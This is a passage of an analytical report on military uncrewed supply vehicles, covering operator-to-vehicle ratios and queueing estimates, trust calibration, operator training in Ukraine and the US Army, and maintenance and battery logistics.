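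The experiments that Peck reported in December 2026 are to take place at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, during an event called Northern Operational Resilience and Technology Hardening. Cold will strain the hardware by reducing battery capacity and thickening lubricants. Snow will make navigation harder for the software, because it hides ruts and ditches under a smooth surface and falling flakes scatter the lidar's light. Triest and colleagues' vehicle coped fairly well with a snow-covered course, but the course was at its developers' main test site, where they had also collected much of their training data in all four seasons.

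Success in Minnesota would leave the hardest conditions untested. The US military wants Arctic equipment that works down to -50°F (about -46°C), according to *US Army, Navy research labs team up to combat Arctic cold* (Barrett, 2026). Minnesota seldom gets that cold. A robot that hauls sleds well at Camp Ripley would still need a winter of testing in Alaska before soldiers there could safely leave their own sleds behind.

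## How many vehicles one soldier can supervise, and when to trust them

A soldier who no longer has to steer can watch more than one vehicle. The number depends mainly on how often each vehicle needs help and how long the help takes.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a vehicle works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use the average of each to set an upper limit on the number of similar, independent robots one person can manage:

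**vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

If a carrier drives for nine minutes (its neglect time) before it needs a minute of help, the operator can help nine other carriers in the meantime, so the limit is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 vehicles. With continuous remote driving, the neglect time is practically zero, so the formula gives one vehicle.

Neglect time gets shorter on cluttered ground and when the unit demands a higher standard of performance. It also changes with speed. The robot that Jiao and colleagues tested with GPT-5 drove 413 m on average between interventions. A vehicle travelling at 15 km/h covers that distance in about 100 seconds, so with one-minute interventions an operator could manage two. At the robot's actual pace of about 1.2 km/h, the same distance takes around 20 minutes and the formula gives 21 vehicles. A high ratio of vehicles to operators may therefore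 just mean that the vehicles are slow. Counting the stops, all 21 together would cover only about 30 percent more ground per hour than the two faster ones.

### Why ten vehicles is too many

The formula assumes that interventions follow one another without gaps or overlap. Suppose instead that each of ten vehicles needs help a tenth of the time, independently of the others. At any moment, there is a 35 percent chance that none needs help and a 39 percent chance that exactly one does, which leaves a chance of about 26 percent that two or more need help at once.

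Even that is too low, because a vehicle waiting its turn goes on needing help until the operator gets to it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the wait to the formula:

**vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

The wait depends on how many vehicles the operator already supervises. The estimates in the table come from a standard queueing model in which neglect time averages nine minutes and interaction time averages one minute, with both varying randomly.

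| Vehicles assigned | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Vehicles the refined formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 percent | 6 seconds | 9 |
| 4 | 39 percent | 21 seconds | 7 to 8 |
| 6 | 56 percent | 43 seconds | 6 |
| 8 | 71 percent | 75 seconds | 5 |
| 10 | 83 percent | 2 minutes | 4 |

The first and last columns meet at six vehicles, so six is a more realistic limit than ten. Cummings and Mitchell also cite research in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In this example, an operator reaches that point with about eight vehicles.

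Some researchers think the original formula is too cautious. In simulations of robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the formula's estimate. The two results probably differ because they measure different things. The operator in the last row still has 17 percent of the time free, so an eleventh vehicle would increase the total driving even though every vehicle would wait longer. This is worthwhile for survey robots, which lose only time by waiting, but a supply vehicle waiting near the front may lose its cargo.

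A supervisor's average workload can hide times when several vehicles need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person looking after ten robots learning to handle small objects would be busy, on average, between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the object. The paper warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

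### Problems nobody notices

Queues accounted for the smaller part of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Unexpected events required them to change the plan seven times in one half-hour session and thirteen times in the other. The researchers timed how long an aircraft waited while the operator was solving its problem, was busy with another aircraft, or was doing nothing because they had not noticed the problem.

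The three waits averaged 82, 35 and 264 seconds. Since the simulation ran several times faster than real time, the proportions matter more than the seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the waits in the formula reduced the number of aircraft it allowed by 36 to 67 percent. The same reduction would leave three to six of the ten carriers.

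The 36 percent reduction came from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Operators therefore still need to notice when something has gone wrong, even when automation makes the routine decisions. But only three people tried each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

### Experiments with several vehicles

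Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) worked with researchers from the US Army's ground vehicle centre on the closest recent experiment to a supply run, a simulation described in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*. Sixty-six people, with an average age of 24, each supervised two self-driving UGVs on separate paths over rough ground. The vehicles did not respond to minor hazards, slowed down for moderate ones, and stopped and signalled for help at serious ones. The supervisor could take over with a steering wheel and pedals, and also had to check whether the vehicles had identified the right targets. Between these tasks, the supervisor counted objects in still pictures. At one point in each run, one vehicle stopped for help just as the other slowed down.

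The researchers paused each run five times and asked people what each vehicle was doing, what that meant and what would happen next. They did not measure workload. On average, people got 22 of 30 answers right in the first run and 24 in the second, after reviewing their performance between runs. Even with two vehicles, they misunderstood or lost track of a good part of what was going on. The improvement may have come from practice rather than the review, since nobody did a second run without the review.

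Stevenson (2025), in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, did measure workload, using the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire where people rate how demanding a task felt. The same Army centre took part. Forty teams of six drove a simulated convoy of three vehicles, each with a driver and a lookout. Self-driving significantly reduced the drivers' workload but didn't change the lookouts', which was higher overall. A supply unit could easily repeat this pattern if it automated the steering but left one soldier to watch for drones, follow the map and answer the radio.

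*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines field exercises in which a single commander ran a mixed force of ground and air robots. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the exercises at US Army urban training sites. The commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the last exercise, which used more than 100 vehicles, body sensors also provided a workload estimate. According to Oregon State University, the estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions.

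Even if one soldier can command a swarm of 100 robots, the same soldier may not be able to supervise 100 supply vehicles. A swarm commander can give one order to many robots, so each robot takes up less of the commander's time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains this effect and cites earlier work in which one operator could command between eight and twelve robots. Supply vehicles usually go to different places and get stuck separately, so the soldier has to help each one individually. A swarm can also finish its job after losing a few robots, but soldiers waiting for water need the particular vehicle carrying it to arrive.

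Changes in the number of vehicles also affect the operator's workload and accuracy. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. They tended to rate their workload higher after the number of drones fell by two than when it had stayed constant. When the number rose by eight or more, they identified the missing drone less accurately.

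The task was artificial, and software could easily report a missing drone. But an operator who loses two vehicles from a group may not feel relieved straight away. An operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's eight vehicles may make more mistakes, which is a reason to hand them over a few at a time.

### Too much trust and too little

A supervisor's trust determines how long a vehicle goes unattended. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) split neglect time into how long the robot can work by itself and how long the person thinks it can. In their experiment, the two most common formulas overestimated how many robots people managed. In their model, this overestimate grows as the person's judgment gets further from the robot's real ability.

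Suppose a carrier can drive unattended for nine minutes, but the soldier doesn't trust it for more than four. If each check takes a minute, the soldier can manage five carriers instead of ten. This undertrust wastes the automation. A soldier who believes the same carrier can drive for fifteen minutes may accept sixteen of them, and each could then be stuck for six minutes before anyone looked at it. Such overtrust is more dangerous because the higher ratio of carriers to soldiers looks like an improvement.

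People can come to trust a robot without knowing when it will fail. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports on 16 real search missions with teams of robots. Operators trusted the robots more after watching them work on their own, although they did not always understand what the robots were doing. That trust may have been justified, but operators who can't tell why a robot chose a path will find it hard to predict which paths it can't handle.

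Sustained attention falls when operators have little to do. The unnoticed problems in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment are a warning about this, because the researchers counted them only when the operator was inactive. Operators could also miss problems by concentrating too hard on something else. When the software suggested ways to avoid busy periods later in the mission, some became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. The sessions lasted only half an hour, and Ukrainian evacuations can take 12 hours or more, so the experiment probably understates the problem for a tired crew.

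Taking over suddenly is difficult because the supervisor first has to work out where the vehicle is, what it was trying to do and why it stopped. Crandall and colleagues model this as a switching interval, during which the robot's performance may keep getting worse even though the person has already turned to it. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this interval separately, because mouse clicks show when someone selects a vehicle but not when they understand its situation.

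When a soldier takes remote control of one vehicle, the others keep moving. If a soldier supervising ten carriers has to drive one remotely for ten minutes, most of the other nine will probably need help before the soldier is free. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators helping automated road vehicles past road works, raises the question of how many extra operators a control centre needs when one vehicle requires a takeover. Its proposed display shows a second vehicle's front camera while the operator works on the first. That may help with two vehicles, but a unit with ten would need a second driver on call.

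### Did the paratroopers trust the vehicles too much?

The 82nd Airborne's month with four ULTRA carriers is the best-known case of soldiers learning to trust supply vehicles in the field. Dibernardo and Rowland write in their Modern War Institute account that soldiers came to trust the vehicles, and stopped treating them as a novelty, after repeatedly watching them do simple jobs reliably. More soldiers learned to give them tasks, and demand for the vehicles rose across the brigade.

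Repeated use is a sensible way to build trust, and a better one than a company's demonstration. The rise in demand is good evidence that the soldiers found the vehicles useful. But without counts of failures and interventions, nobody can tell whether the soldiers trusted the vehicles too much or too little.

The soldiers could not have learned the failure rate very precisely either. A vehicle that succeeded on all of its dozen or so runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 22 percent, though someone who saw those runs would naturally expect the next one to succeed. Trust earned on simple errands may also be misplaced in woods and mud.

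A unit could easily check whether its soldiers trust the vehicles the right amount. Before each run, the soldier in charge would write down the chance that the vehicle will finish without help. If soldiers estimate 90 percent for each of 50 runs and the vehicles finish 45 without help, their trust is about right overall. Sorting the runs by terrain would show whether they are overconfident in the woods and too cautious on tracks.

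### One soldier for many vehicles, or two for one

American planners want one soldier to run many vehicles. Colonel Scott Shaw, who directed the development of manoeuvre capabilities at Fort Moore, said in the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* that in some cases the Army still had a ratio of "two Soldiers to one robot". He wanted soldiers to control several robots, in the air and on the ground, from one device.

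Ukrainian experience is still close to Shaw's starting point. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator, and that operator attention and connectivity are the two main limits on large robot fleets. This is an analyst's judgement, not a survey of operators, but it fits reports of crews in which a navigator helps the driver or a second team flies an escort drone.

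The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of vehicle. Ukrainian crews mostly drive by remote control, for which the formula gives at most one vehicle per operator, while the planners are counting on vehicles that drive themselves. Their hope depends on neglect times that no army has published for supply vehicles under fire.

Self-driving would also remove only some of the people. Suppose each robot now needs a driver, a navigator and two people to fly an escort drone, or 16 people for four robots. If one soldier could supervise all four robots, but each still needed its own escort, the total would fall to nine. That is a worthwhile saving, but eight of the nine would still be flying escort drones.

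One soldier can more easily supervise several trucks in a convoy, such as the one-to-four system at Fort Polk, because the followers don't each need separate directions. The formula doesn't fit convoys well because one stuck follower can delay the others, so the trucks aren't independent. *Heuristics for Multi-Vehicle Routing Problem Considering Human-Robot Interactions* (Chirala, Sundar and colleagues, 2022), written partly by Army researchers, presents a method for routing crewed vehicles that lead UGVs. The method accounts for the effort people spend managing each team, so it can favour two small teams over one large one, even if the extra team means more driving.

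The right number of vehicles per soldier can also change during a trip. One soldier might supervise six carriers on a good track behind the front, then pass each to its own operator for the last stretch, where the ground is worse and a stuck vehicle is most exposed. The unit would still need enough trained operators for the busiest moment, which would mean six if all the carriers reached the last stretch together.

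## Training operators and the leaders who employ the vehicles

A unit that needs six operators for the last stretch of a supply run has to start training them weeks in advance. In Ukraine, the army, individual brigades and private schools run courses, some as short as five days. The US Army mostly teaches soldiers to use a vehicle when it arrives at their unit, and gives its longer courses to leaders and a small group of technicians. American officers still disagree about whether operating the vehicles should be a separate job.

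### What an operator has to learn

Before the vehicle moves, the operator charges the battery, tests the motors, cameras and link, and checks the lost-link setting. Detours can double a planned route, as the crew near Vovchansk found, so a trainee planning a 20 km round trip should have enough charge for 40 km, plus a reserve for cold weather and waiting.

Loading affects how easily the vehicle rolls over. For a stationary vehicle on a side slope, a simple estimate is:

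**tipping angle = arctan (half the width across the tracks ÷ height of the centre of gravity)**

A loaded robot that is 1 m wide, with its centre of gravity 50 cm above the ground, tips over on a 45-degree side slope. Stacking ammunition boxes until the centre of gravity rises to 80 cm reduces that angle to 32 degrees. A moving robot can tip on a gentler slope, because one track may climb a stone while the other drops into a hole. The operator can't feel the robot lean, so loading is the best time to prevent a rollover. A casualty lying flat keeps the weight low, but someone has to strap them in and test the intercom if there is one.

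Trainees must then learn to read terrain through a camera, which makes slopes look flatter and hides ditches. In one cheap exercise, a trainee drives the vehicle up to a ditch, estimates its depth from the screen, and then walks out and measures it. After a few dozen attempts, trainees should at least know which mistakes they tend to make.

When planning a route, the operator chooses places to halt under cover, a second route back, and a point after which turning back no longer makes sense. The operator also has to work out where the signal will fail, which requires knowing which communication links the vehicle carries, what blocks each one, and how long a relay drone can fly on its battery.

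An instructor can test trainees on lost-link drills by cutting the connection without warning. The trainee should be able to mark the vehicle's last known position on a map, state what it is doing now and when that will change, and name the people who need to know. A mistake may send soldiers to search the wrong area.

Recovery training covers how to free or tow a stuck vehicle and when to abandon it. Afterwards, the crew should report where the signal dropped and where the vehicle got stuck, because the next crew will probably cross the same ground.

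### When the vehicle does the driving

Self-driving changes this list but doesn't shorten it much. An officer who served with the 82nd Airborne Division in the Middle East argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that as drones take over navigation, soldiers spend less effort on flying and more on supervising several machines, checking the software's recommendations and keeping the network running. The article is mostly about small aircraft, which can navigate more easily than a vehicle in mud, so the change will probably come more slowly on the ground. The table applies the same reasoning to supply vehicles.

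| Skill | Remote driving | Self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Takes up most of the run | Rarely needed, but usually in the hardest places |
| Reading terrain | Continuous, from the video | Before departure on a map, and whenever the vehicle stops for help |
| Route planning | The operator can correct a poor plan on the way | Matters more, because nobody may notice a poor plan in time |
| Managing the link | Constant | Less video to send, but the link has to work when the vehicle needs help |
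| Lost-link drills | The vehicle often just stops | More settings to choose from and a larger area to search |
| Checking the software | Little | Spotting a wrong position, an old map or a bad path |
| Loading and recovery | Needed on every run or after a failure | About the same |

Soldiers will lose their steering skills if they seldom use them. In the 82nd Airborne's trial, each ULTRA carrier made about twelve runs in a month. If every run had needed one three-minute takeover, a soldier responsible for one carrier would have driven by hand for 36 minutes that month, compared with 88.5 hours for the Ukrainian robot in the Lowy Institute's account. A unit with self-driving vehicles would have to schedule manual driving practice, preferably over bad ground.

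The US Army already has a similar worry about navigation. *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) reported in December that the Army was putting new emphasis on basic skills in case soldiers lose GPS and radio. An operator whose screen has gone blank needs the same map skills to find the vehicle.

### Ukraine's schools

The Ukrainian army opened its first school for ground-robot operators in November 2024. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *First school for training operators of unmanned ground systems created*, soldiers there use purpose-built software and real vehicles to train on about ten types of vehicle for supply, engineering and special tasks. Graduates receive a military registration specialty, an official record of the job they can do, which helps the army post them to units that need operators.

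The General Staff's announcement gives neither the length of the course nor a pass mark. Ten types is a lot for one school to teach. A trainee who had to learn all ten in eleven days would have about a day for each.

The 3rd Assault Brigade opened its own school for ground-robot operators in March 2025. The school's founder, Viktor Pavlov, commands a platoon of ground robots in the brigade. In Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Separate Assault Brigade UGV Operator School* (2025), Pavlov said that few courses existed for civilians, many of whom might soon join the army. The school's courses cover supply, engineering and combat vehicles. Soldiers train for eleven days, while civilians take a basic five-day course that leaves out military secrets.

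At eight hours a day, the brigade's eleven-day course for soldiers provides 88 hours of training, almost exactly the time the robot in the Lowy Institute's account spent moving in one month. A new graduate may therefore double their total experience within weeks of reaching the front. The course is close to the bottom of the range for aerial-drone operators in Ukraine, who train for two to six weeks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Від симулятора до фронту*. The article notes that someone can learn to fly in days but needs weeks of practice for combat missions.

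Media Center Ukraine's *Ukraine’s 3rd Assault Brigade certifies over 500 in UGV systems operations* (2025) reports that 507 people had trained at the school in the four months to July 2025. Pavlov said most of them were civilians, so at most 253 were soldiers. The total also includes people who took only an introductory course, and the school had only recently started its course for soldiers.

By September 2025 there were several other ways to learn the job. dev.ua's *Want to become a ground robot operator?* describes the main ones, including a Third Army Corps academy that combines theory, simulators and field training. A simulator suits link drills because an instructor can repeatedly delay the picture by half a second or black it out without losing a robot. It is less useful for learning to drive in mud, because its accuracy is limited by how well the programmers understood real mud.

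The same dev.ua article gives a rare pass figure for an online course that soldiers can take in the army's Army+ app. The course has video lessons and tests on types of robot, maintenance and how to fit the robots into a unit's work. Only 36 percent of students complete it successfully. The article attributes this to the course's difficulty, though people also give up on online courses because they are busy or bored. The certificate shows that a soldier knows some facts about robots, but not whether they can drive one.

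The Ukrainian government then began paying private schools to train operators. In late 2025 the Ministry of Defence certified the first seven, listed in its *MoD certified the first seven schools for ground robotic system operators*. They include the Boryviter Military School, the Dignitas Fund and at least one school that, judging by its name, started with aerial reconnaissance. Certified schools can issue operator certificates, and the ministry planned to pay for thousands of soldiers to attend by the end of the year.

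Ukraine probably needs thousands of people to crew its ground robots. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August 2026. If every operator completed 18 runs a month, as many as one unit got from a single robot, 25,000 missions would take about 1,400 operators. Adding a navigator for each operator brings the total to 2,800 people, before allowing for failed runs, leave and casualties.

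In December 2025 Ukraine's defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, signed an order that allows schools for aerial-drone pilots to train and certify ground-robot operators too. Official descriptions differ on who writes the courses. ArmyInform's *UAV pilot schools granted the right to train ground robotic systems specialists* says the schools do. The Ministry of Defence's *MoD expands training and certification opportunities for operators of ground robotic systems* says self-regulatory organisations write them and also certify the instructors. The ministry's account is probably more reliable because the order is its own, although the schools may do the drafting in practice.

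Both versions leave the Armed Forces to check the quality of the training. This check matters because schools have a reason to pass weak trainees if the state pays for each one. Drone-pilot schools can expand quickly because their instructors already understand jamming, batteries and video links, but those instructors may know less about loading a robot or getting one out of a ditch.

The order also allows a military unit to give a civilian a voucher for a certified school. A graduate can then join the army specifically as a ground-robot operator. This lets the unit choose its recruit in advance and spares the recruit the uncertainty of an ordinary call-up.

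Drone Force, the recruiting centre for uncrewed systems in Ukraine's Land Forces, trains recruits in the opposite order. They sign a contract, complete basic military training and then learn their trade. This order seems safer for anyone who will work near the front, where a robot's crew has to hide from drones like everyone else. A voucher graduate still needs basic military training before going there.

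*Built by Ukrainian officers from real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) describes DWAC, a Ukrainian drone-warfare course that has earned "NATO Selected" status and trained officers from more than ten countries. The course covers drone warfare generally, so it is at most a first step toward training foreign operators of supply robots.

### American lessons on delivery, and a course for leaders

When the US Army issues a new vehicle, a team delivers it to the unit, prepares it for use and teaches the soldiers to operate and repair it. The Army calls this instruction new equipment training. An official quoted in the US Army's *Fielding, training ensures Soldiers have what they need* said it lasts from a few hours to many weeks, depending on the equipment's complexity.

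A manufacturer's representative taught paratroopers in North Carolina to use the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport (S-MET), the carrier that follows infantry on foot. The training covered the instruments and controls, tactical use, and a set of crew drills (Womack, 2023, *Airborne Soldiers drop test new Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport*). The soldiers then put the carrier through manoeuvre drills after each parachute drop.

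Womack doesn't say how many hours the training took. It was probably toward the short end of the Army's range, because the operator steers with a one-handed controller and can usually see the vehicle. Ordinary infantry soldiers have since used the S-MET. Wilson and Everett (2024) filmed an infantryman from the Iowa National Guard demonstrating one during an exercise in Minnesota. *10th Mountain Division trains on the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport* (McCarty, 2025) shows an infantry company using one in Germany. These short videos show who operates the carrier, but not how well they operate it.

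A unit that trains its operators only once loses that knowledge as soldiers leave. If a third of a platoon's soldiers move on each year, only 44 percent of those taught by the manufacturer's representative are still there after two years. The unit then needs its own instructors, or the remaining soldiers will pass on only what they remember. Lessons designed for a carrier that stays within sight also leave out much of what a last-mile operator needs, such as how to plan a route several kilometres long and what to do when the signal drops.

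Leaders have a separate course at Fort Benning in Georgia, the Robotic Autonomous Systems Leader Tactics Course (RASLT). The Army planned three pilots of it in fiscal 2026, each lasting three weeks. Murnin (2026), in *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*, outlines what students do:

- **Week one:** types of autonomous system and what UGVs can do. Students then act as a company commander with robots attached, while an instructor plays an enemy who adapts to their plan.
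- **Week two:** small drones, the radio spectrum, and how terrain and weather affect the machines. Students plan a defence as the commander of an armoured company.
- **Week three:** leadership and ethics, followed by an exercise in which robots have to support an attack.

None of these exercises centres on supply or evacuation, even though infantry leaders will have to decide when to send the last-mile vehicle. An exercise with one vehicle, one wounded soldier and a platoon that has run out of water would prepare them better for that decision.

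The course is for officers from first lieutenant to major and for sergeants first class and above, preferably those about to join a unit that has robots. Squad leaders are usually too junior to attend, even though one of them may well have to decide at night whether to send the robot out again or wait for the fog to come back.

The 2nd Cavalry Regiment, an Army unit based in Germany, wants to train soldiers more widely in unmanned systems. *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say* (Stassis, 2026) reports that officials at an Army conference in October 2026 listed "new basics" for the regiment: using aerial drones, countering enemy drones and using ground vehicles. Soldiers are to learn all of these to one common standard.

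### The robotics technician

The US Army's first full-time robotics specialists are warrant officers, who rank between sergeants and commissioned officers and usually spend their careers on one technical subject. The first ten graduated as Robotics Technicians (Army job code 390A) at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on 2 October 2026.

The job grew out of special operations. Chief Warrant Officer 5 Michael Updike, who designed the programme, said the idea dated from 2022 (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). Commanders from brigade level up did not know how to fit robots into their operations. The first applicants had to be serving in special operations units already, but did not need to be Special Forces soldiers (Soldier Systems Daily, *US Army Opens Recruiting for Robotics Warrant Officer MOS*). They also had to be able to serve for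 three years after their basic warrant officer course.

The strict selection process involved interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of basic coding, software and robotics. The 19-week course included UGVs, aerial drones, electronic warfare and mesh networks, in which each machine can relay signals for the others. Candidates also had to build drones that navigate without GPS or radio (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). For the final test, they designed, printed and coded a new robot in field conditions (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*).

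The graduates will mostly advise commanders rather than drive vehicles. The school at Fort Bragg trains people for these jobs separately, according to *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026). One course trains operators to pilot, deploy and maintain robots. Another, 18-week course trains "integrators" to take a robot apart and rebuild it for a task that standard equipment can't do. The integrator course appears closely related to the technicians' course and ends with a two-week exercise against a live opponent who is free to respond.

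The operators' course is the more relevant of the two for a supply unit. Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS* describes students learning to fly and build drones, manage batteries and payloads, and deal with jamming. The training on batteries, payloads and jamming applies to ground vehicles almost unchanged.

A brigade has about 4,000 soldiers, so one technician can't drive its supply vehicles. The technician can plan how to use them, adapt them when the enemy changes its jamming, and teach the people who drive them. Teaching may be the most valuable of these jobs, because it would give units a replacement for the manufacturer's representative.

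It is uncertain how widely the job will spread. In a memo on 1 October 2026, the acting Army Secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of posts for these technicians, and for specialists in small aerial drones, in "all applicable Army units". The same memo sets up a new Army command for autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). General Christopher LaNeve said the Army was already extending the technician's job across the force, but a spokesman told DefenseScoop only that this might happen. The word "applicable" also leaves it unclear whether a brigade support battalion will get a technician.

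### Extra duty or specialist trade

The commanders who backed the technician's job think it is too much to ask an infantry soldier to operate a robot as an extra duty. Lieutenant General Jonathan Braga, who led Army special operations in 2024, argued that the United States would not out-compete China and Russia by adding robots to an "already saturated career field". Jerry Brown, a senior warrant officer, said of Special Forces teams in an Army release quoted by Fletcher that the work "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat". Major General Jason Slider, who commanded the school, thought the mental load was too great for a single short course.

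These three helped create the new job, so their support for it is unsurprising. They were also talking about teams of twelve, where every extra task falls on someone who already has several.

The Modern War Institute article makes a broader case for a recognised specialty for drone operators. Its author recalls a drone site where one computer could take in up to twenty sensor feeds at once. Across a brigade that would mean hundreds of feeds, and somebody had to work out which of the software's detections were false. Software and jamming change so often that a one-off course goes out of date. The Army also loses skills when it moves good operators to posts without drones, and a specialty would let it keep track of them. The proposed model is the mortar team, whose members have their own trade but live and fight with the infantry.

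Most of this concerns finding and attacking targets, and a supply vehicle produces far less information to sort through. But the points about changing technology and lost skills are just as relevant to supply.

The main argument for training any soldier to operate the vehicles, rather than only specialists, is that a platoon needs enough operators. If only two people in a platoon can run its supply vehicle, the platoon cannot use it when one is wounded and the other is asleep. Ukrainian evacuations can last 15 to 20 hours, and two people working one eight-hour shift each can cover only 16. Setting aside three posts for specialist operators would also take 7.5 percent of a platoon of about 40 away from other duties.

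Better software should strengthen this argument, because a vehicle that needs only a destination and someone to load it is more like a truck than a weapon system. The Modern War Institute article agrees that autonomy reduces the need for piloting skill, and in the 82nd Airborne's trial, more soldiers learned to give the ULTRA carriers tasks as the month went on.

It is hard to find time for practice because the 2nd Cavalry Regiment's new basics must share the training schedule with marksmanship, first aid and now the map and compass. A soldier who gets one four-hour afternoon a month with the vehicle spends 48 hours a year at the controls, a little over half the hours the Ukrainian robot drove in a month.

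Ukraine mostly relies on specialists to operate its ground robots. It gives operators their own military specialty, and its robot units also recruit engineers, signallers and system administrators. This seems right for remote driving near the front, because a crew that prepares its own robot and then spends 12 hours steering a casualty around craters has no time for another job. Operating a self-driving carrier on a track well behind the front is much more suitable as an extra duty for soldiers with other jobs.

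A last-mile unit could reasonably train a few full-time operators and teach everyone else a much smaller set of skills. Soldiers who come out of a dugout to meet a robot should at least know how to stop it, unload it and strap in a casualty. They may have to do this in the dark, with no operator within 10 km.

### Does the training work?

Armies have published much more about how many people they train than about what the training achieves. No one can tell from the number of people trained, 507 at the brigade's school and ten American technicians, whether graduates lose fewer robots. The technicians' later performance would also be a poor test of the training, because their school selected people who were already good. One had almost two decades of experience with drones before the 19-week course, so any good work afterwards may owe little to it.

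Mission counts also don't show whether the training helped. The average Ukrainian unit reported slightly fewer missions in May 2026 than in January, after the state had started paying for operators to attend private schools. The training may have made no difference, or good training may have made up for the inexperienced crews in all the new units.

Laboratory research is only slightly more helpful. Dallas and colleagues could not separate the effect of reviewing a run from that of practice. Young and Kott found that training affects how much operators gain from autonomy, which is a good reason to train people, but an army can't use that finding to choose between five days of training and eleven.

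The Wild UGV tournament in November 2026 came closer to a direct test. It brought together 20 units and included a casualty-evacuation stage, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Hosts First Competition on Evacuating the Wounded Using UGVs* (2026). If crews drive the same course, judges can compare times, rollovers and how much each passenger is jolted. The results would be most useful if the crews also used the same model of robot, since a better robot could make up for poor driving. Units are also likely to send their best people, so the results may not reflect the skill of a typical crew.

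Ukraine could properly compare crews with and without the eleven-day course using fairly modest resources. Suppose crews without the course fail on 40 percent of runs and the army wants to know whether the course cuts that to 30 percent. By a standard calculation, it would need about 360 runs from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Twenty robots per group, each making 18 runs a month, could complete that many in a month. The army would actually need somewhat more runs, because runs by the same crew tend to have similar outcomes.

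The army would have to start logging failed runs, which its points system currently leaves out. It would also have to stop commanders from giving the best operators the worst routes, or trained crews might look worse than untrained ones. Where a school has more applicants than places, it could solve much of this by drawing lots for the next course. The people who miss out could drive the same test route as the graduates before starting their own course a few weeks later.

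## Maintaining, repairing and recovering the vehicles

Most Ukrainian robots need work before their first run. 24 Канал's *Болото, оптоволокно и еще 70 тысяч на доработки* (2026) describes the workshop of the Da Vinci Wolves assault battalion, where mechanics test each new robot for weak points, then add a Starlink terminal, cameras, thermal imaging for night work and sometimes armour. A mechanic known as Fritz estimates that the electronics add 60,000 to 70,000 hryvnias (roughly $1,500) to a machine's cost, not counting extra batteries.

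Slow delivery causes some of this work. An interviewee told Militarnyi that a robot usually takes four to eight months to reach a combat unit from the maker, while needs at the front change every two months. A new robot may therefore arrive two to four changes out of date.

### Who does which job

In a Ukrainian unit with its own workshop, the jobs divide roughly like this:

| Job | Typical work | Who does it |
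|---|---|---|
| Mechanical repair | Tracks, wheels, motors and frame | Operator for simple jobs, unit mechanic for the rest |
| Batteries and charging | Charging, swapping, checking for damage | Operator's crew |
| Sensor cleaning and calibration | Wiping lenses, realigning sensors after a knock | Operator cleans; electronics specialist or maker's staff realign |
| Radio repair | Antennas, satellite terminals, cable | Electronics specialist |
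| Software updates and fault-finding | Installing new versions, reading error logs | Electronics specialist for simple faults, manufacturer for the rest |

Charging batteries takes up much of the crew's time. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes a crew in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade whose batteries should last 20 km but, in deep mud and snow, run down after a one-way trip. Each battery takes about four hours to charge, and the crew can wait six to eight hours before the robot leaves again. If a robot uses two batteries per run and the crew has one charger, the wait is eight hours. With a second pair of batteries and a second charger, the crew would have the next set ready before the robot returned from a five-hour run.

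That second pair can be hard to get. Olexiy Severin, whose company makes the Ravlyk robot, said in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* that units find it harder to buy an extra battery than a new robot, because buying the battery requires several layers of military permission.

Calibration matters much more on a self-driving vehicle than on a remotely driven robot, whose operator can work around a crooked camera. A lidar knocked one degree out of line misplaces an object 50 m away by about 87 cm, or two squares on the kind of map described earlier. The software may then steer into a tree even though the sensors have detected it.

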